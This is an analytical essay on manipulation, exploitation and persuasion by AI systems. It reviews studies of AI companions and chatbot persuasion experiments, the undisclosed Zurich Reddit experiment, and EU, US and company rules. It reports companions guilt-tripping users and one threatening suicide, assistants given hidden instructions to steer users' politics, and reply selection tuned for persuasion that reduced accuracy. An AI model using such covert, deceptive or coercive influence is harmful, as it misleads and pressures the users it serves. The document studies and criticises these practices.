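A fifteen-minute chatbot session reveals little about a relationship that lasts for months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, asked for their care and pushed the relationship forward, sometimes with unwanted sexual advances. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

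Such a small group, recruited partly through online forums, cannot show how common this is. But the study does show how these tactics work on someone who is attached to the companion, which the goodbye experiment could not. Chen and Hiniker call them "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product at the user's expense by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. "Deceptive" may be too narrow, because a user can know that a companion is software and still find it hard to ignore a threat of suicide from something they love.

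The evidence on dependence is mixed. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which companions reduced loneliness, and a randomised trial in which some groups gave a companion time and energy they would otherwise have given other people. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the same sympathetic reply can console one user, trap another and strengthen a third's delusion, which might explain why results differ. They also mention students with nobody else to talk to whose suicidal thoughts eased when they used a companion. A ban on warm replies might remove that benefit.

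Xu and colleagues conclude that safeguards should respond to vulnerable situations as well as to membership of groups such as children or the elderly. A divorce, for example, can make someone vulnerable who was not vulnerable before. This makes Goodin's norm easier to apply to the feed, because a user who is robust at lunchtime may be vulnerable later that day. Xu and colleagues also describe a kind of vulnerability that an attempt to help creates or worsens. For example, an AI companion might relieve someone's loneliness for an evening while displacing the friendships that would have relieved it for longer.

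Their proposal is an ethical framework that has not been tested as a safeguard. It requires a system to notice that someone is lonely in order to protect them, and the same ability would let the system target them. The models that Williams and colleagues trained used cues about their users for this kind of targeting.

### Time spent, harm and intent

Keeping people on an app longer does not necessarily harm them. Someone who spends three hours a day messaging a sister abroad may be glad to do so. In the goodbye experiment, the most effective farewell added 82 seconds on average. Those seconds might have been harmless or might have led to a wasted night, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Bhargava and Velasquez likewise treat long hours on social media as evidence of addiction, not as addiction itself.

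It is also hard to show what causes the harm. Many studies find that heavy users of social media are unhappier, but unhappy people may simply use it more. Bhargava and Velasquez cite experiments that avoid this problem, including one in which people who gave up Facebook had fewer symptoms of depression a week later than those who kept using it. But these people gave up everything on Facebook, so the experiment does not show that the addictive features caused the harm. A company could test one such feature, the endless feed, by restoring page breaks for a random group of users, then asking everyone how they had slept and whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

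The use of a tactic also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewells came from the developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers knew about them. Bhargava and Velasquez take no position on whether companies mean to addict anyone. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt go further and argue that manipulation through the pursuit of engagement can emerge from a whole system, even if it can't be traced to any one person's intentions.

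This need not excuse the company. Benjamin Ferguson holds that people exploit someone if they gain unfairly and believe, *or ought to have believed*, that their gains wrong that person. On this account, a company cannot avoid the charge of exploitation by choosing not to check whether its gains wrong its users. It has less excuse for not checking its companions' farewells now that researchers have published evidence about them.

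### The night-time feed on each view

To compare the six views fairly, suppose the feed's user is an adult who knows how it works, wants to be asleep and could stop with some effort.

On the agency view, it is hard to say which decision the company has taken from a user who could stop. Saying that the user never got to decide on the two hours as a whole stretches the idea of taking a decision away, since nobody prevented them from deciding. The reasoning view applies directly, because the feed relies on a lapse of judgement. But a thriller can rely on one too, so the lapse alone doesn't give the user a complaint against the company.

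The harm view explains why the user minds being tired the next day, but not why they have a complaint they wouldn't have if a neighbour's crying baby had kept them awake. On the power view, the feed is objectionable because the company decides what appears at one in the morning and the user has no say. But that objection would apply equally to a feed that got everyone to bed at ten. Vrousalis's version of the power view adds disrespect, which brings it closer to the user's complaint.

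On the rights view, Douglas's right against mental interference may cover a feed that trained the user to crave the next post, but it is harder to name a right that a feed violates by serving a craving the user already had. Defenders of the separate-wrongs view can call serving that craving exploitation without broadening the concept, as long as they understand exploitation as Goodin does. On Wertheimer's account, they would have to show that the terms of the exchange are unfair, even though the user isn't asking for better ones.

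The reasoning view and the separate-wrongs view therefore do best, each explaining a different part of the complaint. The reasoning view identifies the lapse that keeps the user awake. Goodin's account explains why the company should not profit from that lapse when it has reason to know the user is lonely and finds it hard to stop. A thriller writer may profit from the same lapse, but does not know which readers are staying up late.

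## What experiments on AI persuasion show about method, honesty and disclosure

Unlike the night-time feed, which gives its user no reason to keep scrolling, a chatbot that argues about politics gives reasons. Researchers can measure how much it changes people's views, check whether its claims are true, and vary what people know about its purpose. In experiments, these often don't go together, so we can't assume that hidden persuasion is objectionable because it is powerful, or that manipulative tactics are the ones that work.

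### Why chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

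The researchers gave the models different strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

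In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations in which AI systems, members of the public, professional canvassers and championship debaters tried to persuade people by text. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved people by about 8 points, while the AI systems moved them by about 13.

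Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These results cast doubt on the view that AI manipulation is a search for psychological weak spots, since the most effective method looked like ordinary argument. But people can respond badly to arguments too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two explanations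 are unobjectionable on the reasoning view. On the third, listeners make a mistake whenever the arguments are numerous but weak.

The data do not show which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying how well they support the conclusion. If twenty weak arguments persuaded people as much as twenty good ones, even a chatbot that said nothing false might be relying on faulty reasoning.

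### Persuasion and truth

In the 2025 study, automated checks that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the models tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the proportion of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

Training a chatbot to persuade can make it less accurate without anyone wanting to deceive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Among the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The system is a clear case of Klenk's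 carelessness, because it selected replies for their effect, whether or not they were true.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it persuaded people no better than before. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, though, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

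Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Suppose one person changes their mind about a policy because of a true statistic, and another changes theirs just as much because of an invented one. The size of the change does not show which of them has a complaint, which is awkward for a version of the harm view that measures wrongful influence by how far it moves people. A harm theorist can look instead at later outcomes, since people who act on false beliefs usually do worse. But the second person seems to have a complaint even if the policy turns out well. The agency view explains that complaint more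 directly, since they made up their mind without knowing what was true.

The agency view is harder to apply, however, when nobody intended the falsehood. Korsgaard's liar works out which statement will produce the decision he wants, whereas these researchers wanted persuasion and got inaccuracy as a by-product. Tarsney's definition of deception still covers the invented statistic, because it depends only on the effect on belief. But an encyclopaedia also contains errors that mislead its readers, and it would be harsh to say that its editors wrong them. The difference is that the editors check what they print. How much checking a speaker owes an audience is a moral question that counting false claims can't settle.

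### Covert and open argument

The experiments so far measured the effects of persuasive conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

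For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It was to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The second and third groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, the third group also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

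| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of the policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median words naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Velez and colleagues detected a very small effect on a finer scale that combined three questions.

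Suppose a company used both the secret instruction and the open conversation on its customers. Most people would object much more to the secret instruction, even though the open conversation moved opinion about twenty times as far. If they were really objecting to strong effects, they should object more to the open conversation. This counts against the view that covert persuasion is wrong because of its power to change minds.

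It does not show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the covert messages were much shorter and 40% of the people in that group never received one. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, and for some of them they instructed the assistant to present social media favourably. That single task moved opinion about five times as far as the eight weeks of passing remarks. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a hidden aim can be effective when the conversation is long enough. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to give all participants the same arguments and tell only half the participants what the chatbot was trying to do.

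A harm theorist might reply that small effects add up. If a real effect of 1 percentage point held across 10 million voters, it would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. This is a good reason to worry about covert persuasion, but the harm is to the public. That harm doesn't explain the complaint of a customer who noticed the arguments, rejected them and voted as planned.

The 40% who never received a message are a harder case. If a company had treated its customers this way, these people would have lost nothing and heard no hidden argument. On the agency view, it is hard to say what decision anyone took from them. On the power view, they would have a complaint, because the company had put itself in a position to steer them and they could not check it. Some people will find this persuasive, while others will think the company only tried to wrong them and failed.

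The actual participants have a weaker complaint than customers would, because they had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, even though they did not know the topic or the method. Someone who downloads an assistant to plan holidays has not accepted that risk.

### Manipulative tactics that fail

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether more manipulative messages change more minds, as one might expect if manipulation worked by getting past people's judgement. Their study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and lets people reflect.

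Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read one-sided information on cards. Others talked to the model, which had a covert goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the rest, they told it not to deceive anyone and didn't mention tactics. The researchers then recorded whether people's beliefs had changed and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

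In the policy conversations, an automated judge checked the model's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instruction did make some difference elsewhere; in the health conversations, for instance, it led more people to switch to the supplement that the model favoured.

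People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. But Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found something similar when they applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to 1,035 conversations in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. None of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs moved.

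Judging a conversation by the influencer's method will therefore often give a different verdict from judging it by the results. On Klenk's account, a guilt trip can be manipulative even if the user laughs it off, because the influencer chose it without caring whether it revealed a reason. On Noggle's account, influence that induces no mistake is at most attempted manipulation. On a simple harm view, the failed guilt trip is unobjectionable if it didn't annoy the user.

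Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation always involves a "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, and may also cause an "outcome harm" if it succeeds. This is a sensible way to design a test, but the experiment does not show that process harm exists. That follows from the definition, so someone who thinks a failed guilt trip is harmless could still accept all the results.

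Counting tactics also requires judging the facts. A detector that treated every frightening message as manipulative would wrongly flag the health chatbot's accurate description of smoking.

### What disclosure changes

The hidden-influence definition implies that telling people about an influence should stop it from being manipulative. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured how far such disclosure stops the influence from working. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. About half saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply, and from then on their interface labelled the chatbot's tactics, explained how these might work on the reader and named the aim they might serve.

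People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the disclosures also thought the chatbot was less ethical and its advice more biased.

Learning that a message comes from an AI seems to matter less than learning the AI's aim and tactics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may care more about what a speaker wants than about whether the speaker is a human or an AI. But the interface disclosed the aim, the tactics and an explanation together, so the experiment does not show how much the aim alone contributed.

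A speaker's aim should matter even when they say only true things, because knowing the aim changes what a listener can reasonably conclude. Suppose there are forty sound studies of universal basic income, twenty favourable and twenty not, and a chatbot accurately describes only the favourable ones. A listener who takes this for a neutral summary will reasonably conclude that the evidence points one way. A listener who knows that the chatbot is arguing a case will conclude only that at least twenty studies are favourable. Both hear the same true sentences, but the first is misled into a false belief because the chatbot hid its purpose.

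Disclosure also lets people refuse. Someone who knows that an assistant wants to talk them out of a political view can decline and ask only for a recipe. This is a reason to disclose even when hiding the purpose misleads nobody about the subject. In some of the conversations Shen and colleagues studied, the chatbot's hidden aim was meant to benefit the user. Suppose a chatbot secretly aims to get a lonely man to see more of his friends, and gives exactly the advice an honest counsellor would. He has no false belief about friendship and is probably better off, so little is wrong on the harm view and most versions of the reasoning view. The agency view still supports an objection, because he did not get to decide whether to let the chatbot try to influence him. The objection seems slight, perhaps because people who ask for advice usually hope the adviser wants them to do well.

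But openness is not always enough. It removes the false impression that a speaker is neutral, but not pressure such as a companion app's pleas to stay. The 3.3-point effect that remained in the experiment also doesn't show whether the chatbot wronged the people it still influenced. They might have found some of its arguments good, or given in to tactics they could see. Participants also had to send at least seven messages to finish the study, whereas an ordinary user could have closed the window at the first warning.

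Disclosure can also be no more accurate than the information behind it. The interface took its labels from the chatbot's own record of its plans. When Smith, Eslami and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them. Outsiders, unlike the company, have to infer the chatbot's instructions from its messages.

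### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on unwitting users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the team posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025.

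Forum members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the AI accounts received 137. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters, who earned them about 3% of the time. The most successful version, which had an 18% success rate, tailored its arguments to traits such as age, gender and politics that the system had inferred from each person's public posts. However, a delta is a public gesture and doesn't show that someone still held the new view a week later.

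Some accounts used to post AI-generated comments on Reddit claimed experiences that no AI could have had. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes personas that included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They said they had checked every comment for harm.

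The university and the moderators judged the experiment by different standards. The university focused on harm, and at first defended publication by saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators objected to the lack of consent. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they said that nobody visits the forum to debate with an AI or to be the subject of an experiment. The researchers later decided not to publish.

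Comparing the case with the other experiments helps to separate the possible wrongs.

| Experiment | What people did not know | What they had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues (covert group) | That the assistant had instructions to argue against their view | A study that might include persuasive information |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Whether they were talking to a person or an AI | A study |
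| University of Zurich | That an AI wrote the comments, that the life stories were invented, and that they were in an experiment | A debate on a public forum |

The experiment on the forum was wrong partly because people had not consented to take part. Trying to persuade them was not wrong in itself, since they had asked others to change their minds. Hiding the AI's identity was not enough to make the experiment wrong either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also concealed whether people were talking to an AI, but those people had agreed to take part in research. The invented life stories were a further wrong. When someone writes that they survived a rape, readers treat what they say about it as testimony, and here there was no experience behind it. Readers could have objected to the lack of consent even without the life stories, and might still have objected to the life stories if they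 had consented to research in general.

This supports the separate-wrongs view, since each complaint has its own remedy. But the agency view also has support, because it connects the complaints. On Korsgaard's account, the forum's members never got to decide whether to contribute to the research, because they did not know about it. The harm view has to rely on effects such as distress, or damage to a forum whose members can no longer assume they are talking to people. These effects may be serious, but members would have had a complaint even if they had never found out about the experiment.

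The researchers' best defence is that the knowledge they gained outweighed the wrong of deceiving people. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their own summary of the study, opens by warning that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. A study of volunteers may not show how well this would work on an unsuspecting public. In Parmer's terms, this defence would make the study an exception to the rule against deceiving people, but the people deceived would still have a complaint. Even if the 18% success rate shows that the danger is real, it can't show that the researchers were entitled to find out in this way.

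### Whether a sound argument can wrong the person it persuades

None of the systems in these experiments used only sound arguments, unlike the imagined AI adviser that posed a problem for the power view. Akbulut and colleagues treat rational persuasion as the more benign kind of influence and leave open whether it can cause harm. It plainly can, since a sound argument might convince a contented man that he has wasted ten years writing a bad novel. Offering a sound argument can also be wrong, as when someone correctly explains to a witness how to lie in court without being caught, though in that case the defendant has grounds for complaint rather than the witness.

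Someone who gives a sound argument can also wrong the listener. An insurance agent might approach a widow at her husband's funeral with an excellent case for changing her policy. Everything the agent says is true and relevant, and she may later be glad she listened, but the agent should have left her alone. The agent wrongs her by intruding, and would have intruded just as much with a bad argument. If the agent had read her letters to learn about her finances, that would also wrong her, regardless of the argument's quality.

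The volume of AI persuasion is also a worry, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and a listener has to take most of them on trust. This need not be a fault, since patients trust doctors in much the same way. But a listener who can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones is responding partly to the speaker's apparent reliability. If the speaker is reliable and slows down when asked, it is hard to see what the listener could complain about. Otherwise, the listener can complain that their trust was misplaced, and the persuasion was less rational than it looked.

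Persuasive strength alone does not seem to be a wrong-making feature. If an argument is sound and the listener wants to hear it, making it more persuasive makes the listener more likely to respond to a good reason. The size of a change in opinion also cannot show by itself that persuasion was excessive. A 13-point change may be too much or too little depending on the strength of the evidence, so a critic first needs to judge how far the evidence should have moved people.

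A defender of the power view can still object to who chooses the arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a company's assistant gives millions of people sound arguments for one side of a question and never mentions equally sound arguments for the other. If it says openly that it is an advocate, it need not have misled anyone. Citizens on the other side may still object that one company has so much control over which good arguments people hear.

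## What one test or several would change in laws, company rules and design reviews

Regulators have to decide whether to fine a company even in hard cases that a philosopher could leave open. Most legislators name several kinds of wrongful influence without trying to settle what they have in common. They then add conditions, such as a minimum level of harm, that determine when officials may act.

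### The two bans in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1) of the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulation and exploitation separately. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

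Both bans require that the system have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and that it cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Point (b) does not, so in principle it could protect a poor person who fully understands a bad deal.

A condition for legal action need not explain why the conduct is wrong. Stealing $40 would still be wrong even if a court refused to hear claims for less than $50. So although Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, that definition doesn't show that legislators accepted the harm view.

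The harm condition limits what the bans can reach. A false low-stock warning is deceptive, but buying an unnecessary coat is rarely a significant harm, nor is losing an hour of sleep. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. Point (a) mentions harm to groups, which may give regulators some room to count these small harms together.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude systems without intentions. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by letting its software, rather than its staff, come up with the guilt trip.

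Neither ban mentions coercion. The agent that threatens to publish private messages hides nothing, and its victim may make a well-informed decision to give in. Prosecutors would probably use the law on blackmail. It is also unclear whether point (b) covers the night-time feed, because loneliness can affect anyone and does not obviously count as a social or economic situation.

### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

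The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 combines a general standard with a list. Its general clause bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The directive then describes misleading practices and aggressive ones, which include harassment, coercion and undue influence. A blacklist sets out practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so officials don't have to show that these practices affected anyone's decision.

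The general clause can cover tactics nobody had thought of in 2005. But professional diligence means roughly the care and honesty people can reasonably expect of a trader, so a reviewer has to know what honesty requires before applying the standard. The standard is therefore closer to a formal label than to an explanation of what the practices have in common.

American federal law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Such benefits can therefore excuse a practice challenged only as unfair, but not a deceptive one. For example, a shop cannot defend a false warning that stock is low by showing that most customers were happy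 with what they bought.

This weighing could excuse the invented app whose late-night notifications helped most users slightly but harmed a vulnerable minority, unless critics showed that the company could have protected that minority without making anyone else worse off. Even then, the company could answer that those users could have avoided the harm by turning off their phones.

The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness comes closer to naming a common feature. It concerns sellers who unreasonably create, or take advantage of, an obstacle to consumers' free decisions. One of its examples is a seller who dismantles a home appliance to inspect it and refuses to put it back together until the owner signs a service contract. That seller creates the obstacle, while Locke's merchant takes advantage of one. The phrase covers both coercion and exploitation, but it depends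 heavily on what counts as "unreasonably", because a builder who charges for repairing storm damage also profits from a customer's lack of alternatives.

| Kind of influence | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | EU consumer directive | US federal consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Deceptive techniques | Misleading practices | Deceptive practices |
| Manipulation | Manipulative or subliminal techniques | Undue influence, or the general clause | Deceptive or unfair, depending on the method |
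| Coercion | Not named | Aggressive practices | Unfair practices |
| Exploitation | Vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Aggressive practices, or the general clause | Unfair practices |

### The European proposals on addictive design

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide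 turnover for some widespread infringements.

The proposal keeps the general clause, bans online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and adds ten digital practices to the blacklist. The ten practices range from false low-stock claims to nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), so the shopping assistant's lie would be illegal whether or not the customer believed it.

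The Commission treats addictive features more leniently. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, and mainly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience of the products. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

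There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since hardly anyone wants a shop to lie about its stock, while many people like autoplay. But an off switch helps only those who use it, and someone who can't stop scrolling at one in the morning may not open the settings menu. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, asks whether some of these features might already be unlawful as manipulation, and warns that an off switch should not become a convenient defence.

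Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two clarifications that bear on the night-time feed. The first would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so a law written for purchases could cover an hour of scrolling. The second would recognise vulnerability that comes from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and an ordinary lonely evening might not be grave enough.

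The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too (ITIF 2026). The objection to "excessive" is fair, because the word means nothing without a standard for how much is too much. But the feed's user can complain without a diagnosis, because they wanted to sleep and the company had reason to know that they found it hard to stop.

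### What the lawsuits allege

In the United States, most of the pressure on addictive design has come from lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July. According to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), the jury had decided that Meta built its platforms to keep young people hooked and did not care how this affected them.

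A negligence claim requires both carelessness and harm. The carelessness resembles what Klenk finds in manipulation and Ferguson finds in exploitation, since a company can be negligent without meaning to addict anyone. But a user who was not harmed has no claim, even if the company treated them as carelessly as it treated the users it harmed.

According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), thousands of other lawsuits go further by alleging that companies *knowingly* sought to addict children. A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two teenagers who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, and Meta did so around the start of the trial. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the last defendant settled on 2 November, so this jury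 will not decide what kind of wrong, if any, the companies committed.

Meta also agreed in August to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over its platforms' harm to teenagers, and promised to change how Instagram and Facebook work for them. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed the largest court penalty, ordering Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal. The complaint in that case was deception, so making the feed less compelling would not have addressed it.

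Lawsuits over companion chatbots have combined several claims. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. She alleged defective design, failure to warn, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, without a verdict on which of these claims was valid.

In the same month, a California law on companion chatbots took effect. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed this provision. The law addresses one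 kind of false belief and some of the gravest harms, but it does much less about a companion that makes adults feel guilty for saying goodbye when they know it is software.

### What AI companies tell their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule permits the health chatbot's frightening description of smoking and forbids the companion app's plea if the app cannot be lonely.

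Anthropic also sets limits that businesses using Claude cannot override. One is that Claude must not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, exploiting emotions or threats. These examples closely match the shopping assistant, the companion app and the threatening agent. But "against their interests" is a condition that the general rule lacks. If a business told Claude to use a guilt trip to keep Tonya away from an abusive partner, the guilt trip would serve her interests, and only the general rule would clearly forbid it.

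By contrast, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, bar the assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. They count psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. This rule resembles the agency view because it concerns whose ends the conversation serves. Taken alone, it would not clearly cover a shopping assistant that lies on a retailer's instructions, because the agenda is the retailer's, but OpenAI has separate honesty rules for that. In late 2025, OpenAI also added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

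Neither company relies on a single rule, and both sets of rules mainly govern how a model deals with the person it is talking to. A feed may write nothing itself, so its developers would need a rule about how software selects and times other people's posts.

### Whether a disclosure check is enough

Anthropic's constitution also contains a check that could serve as a single test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out, something has probably gone wrong. The check is quick to apply and needs no definition of manipulation. It would catch a hidden instruction to argue against a user's politics, and probably a farewell chosen because it keeps people from leaving.

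If the threatening agent applied the check, it would have no reason to hide the threat, and the victim could not be upset to *find out* about something they already knew. Locke's merchant might likewise state his price of 5,000 pounds openly.

The check could also cover whether the influencer would let a wider audience know about the influence. Many blackmailers would not want the public to read their messages, and the merchant might not want other captains to hear about the price. But an employer who fires anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays might willingly print the rule in every contract. A publicity test depends on what embarrasses the influencer or the audience, which does not always match what is wrong.

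Vrousalis's test of respect asks whether people could explain their reasons openly without having *cause* for shame. An employer who threatens people's jobs would therefore not pass merely by feeling no shame. But a reviewer would need to know already whether the threat is shameful, so the test gives little help in a disputed case.

A disclosure check can also raise false alarms. A man planning a surprise party doesn't want his sister-in-law to know why he suggested a walk, and a buyer at an auction doesn't want to reveal the most she would pay. Anthropic offers the check as a warning sign of manipulation, not a complete test of wrongful influence. A few false alarms matter little in a warning sign, and the check's failure to catch open threats is a reason to have a separate rule about threats.

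### A review of the night-time feed

Suppose the feed belongs to a company whose ranking software has identified 50,000 users who tend to scroll when lonely. It serves them more gripping posts after midnight, and they stay for two hours on average, or 100,000 hours a night in total. Most have to get up for work. A reviewer is considering three fixes that the company has tested. These numbers are invented.

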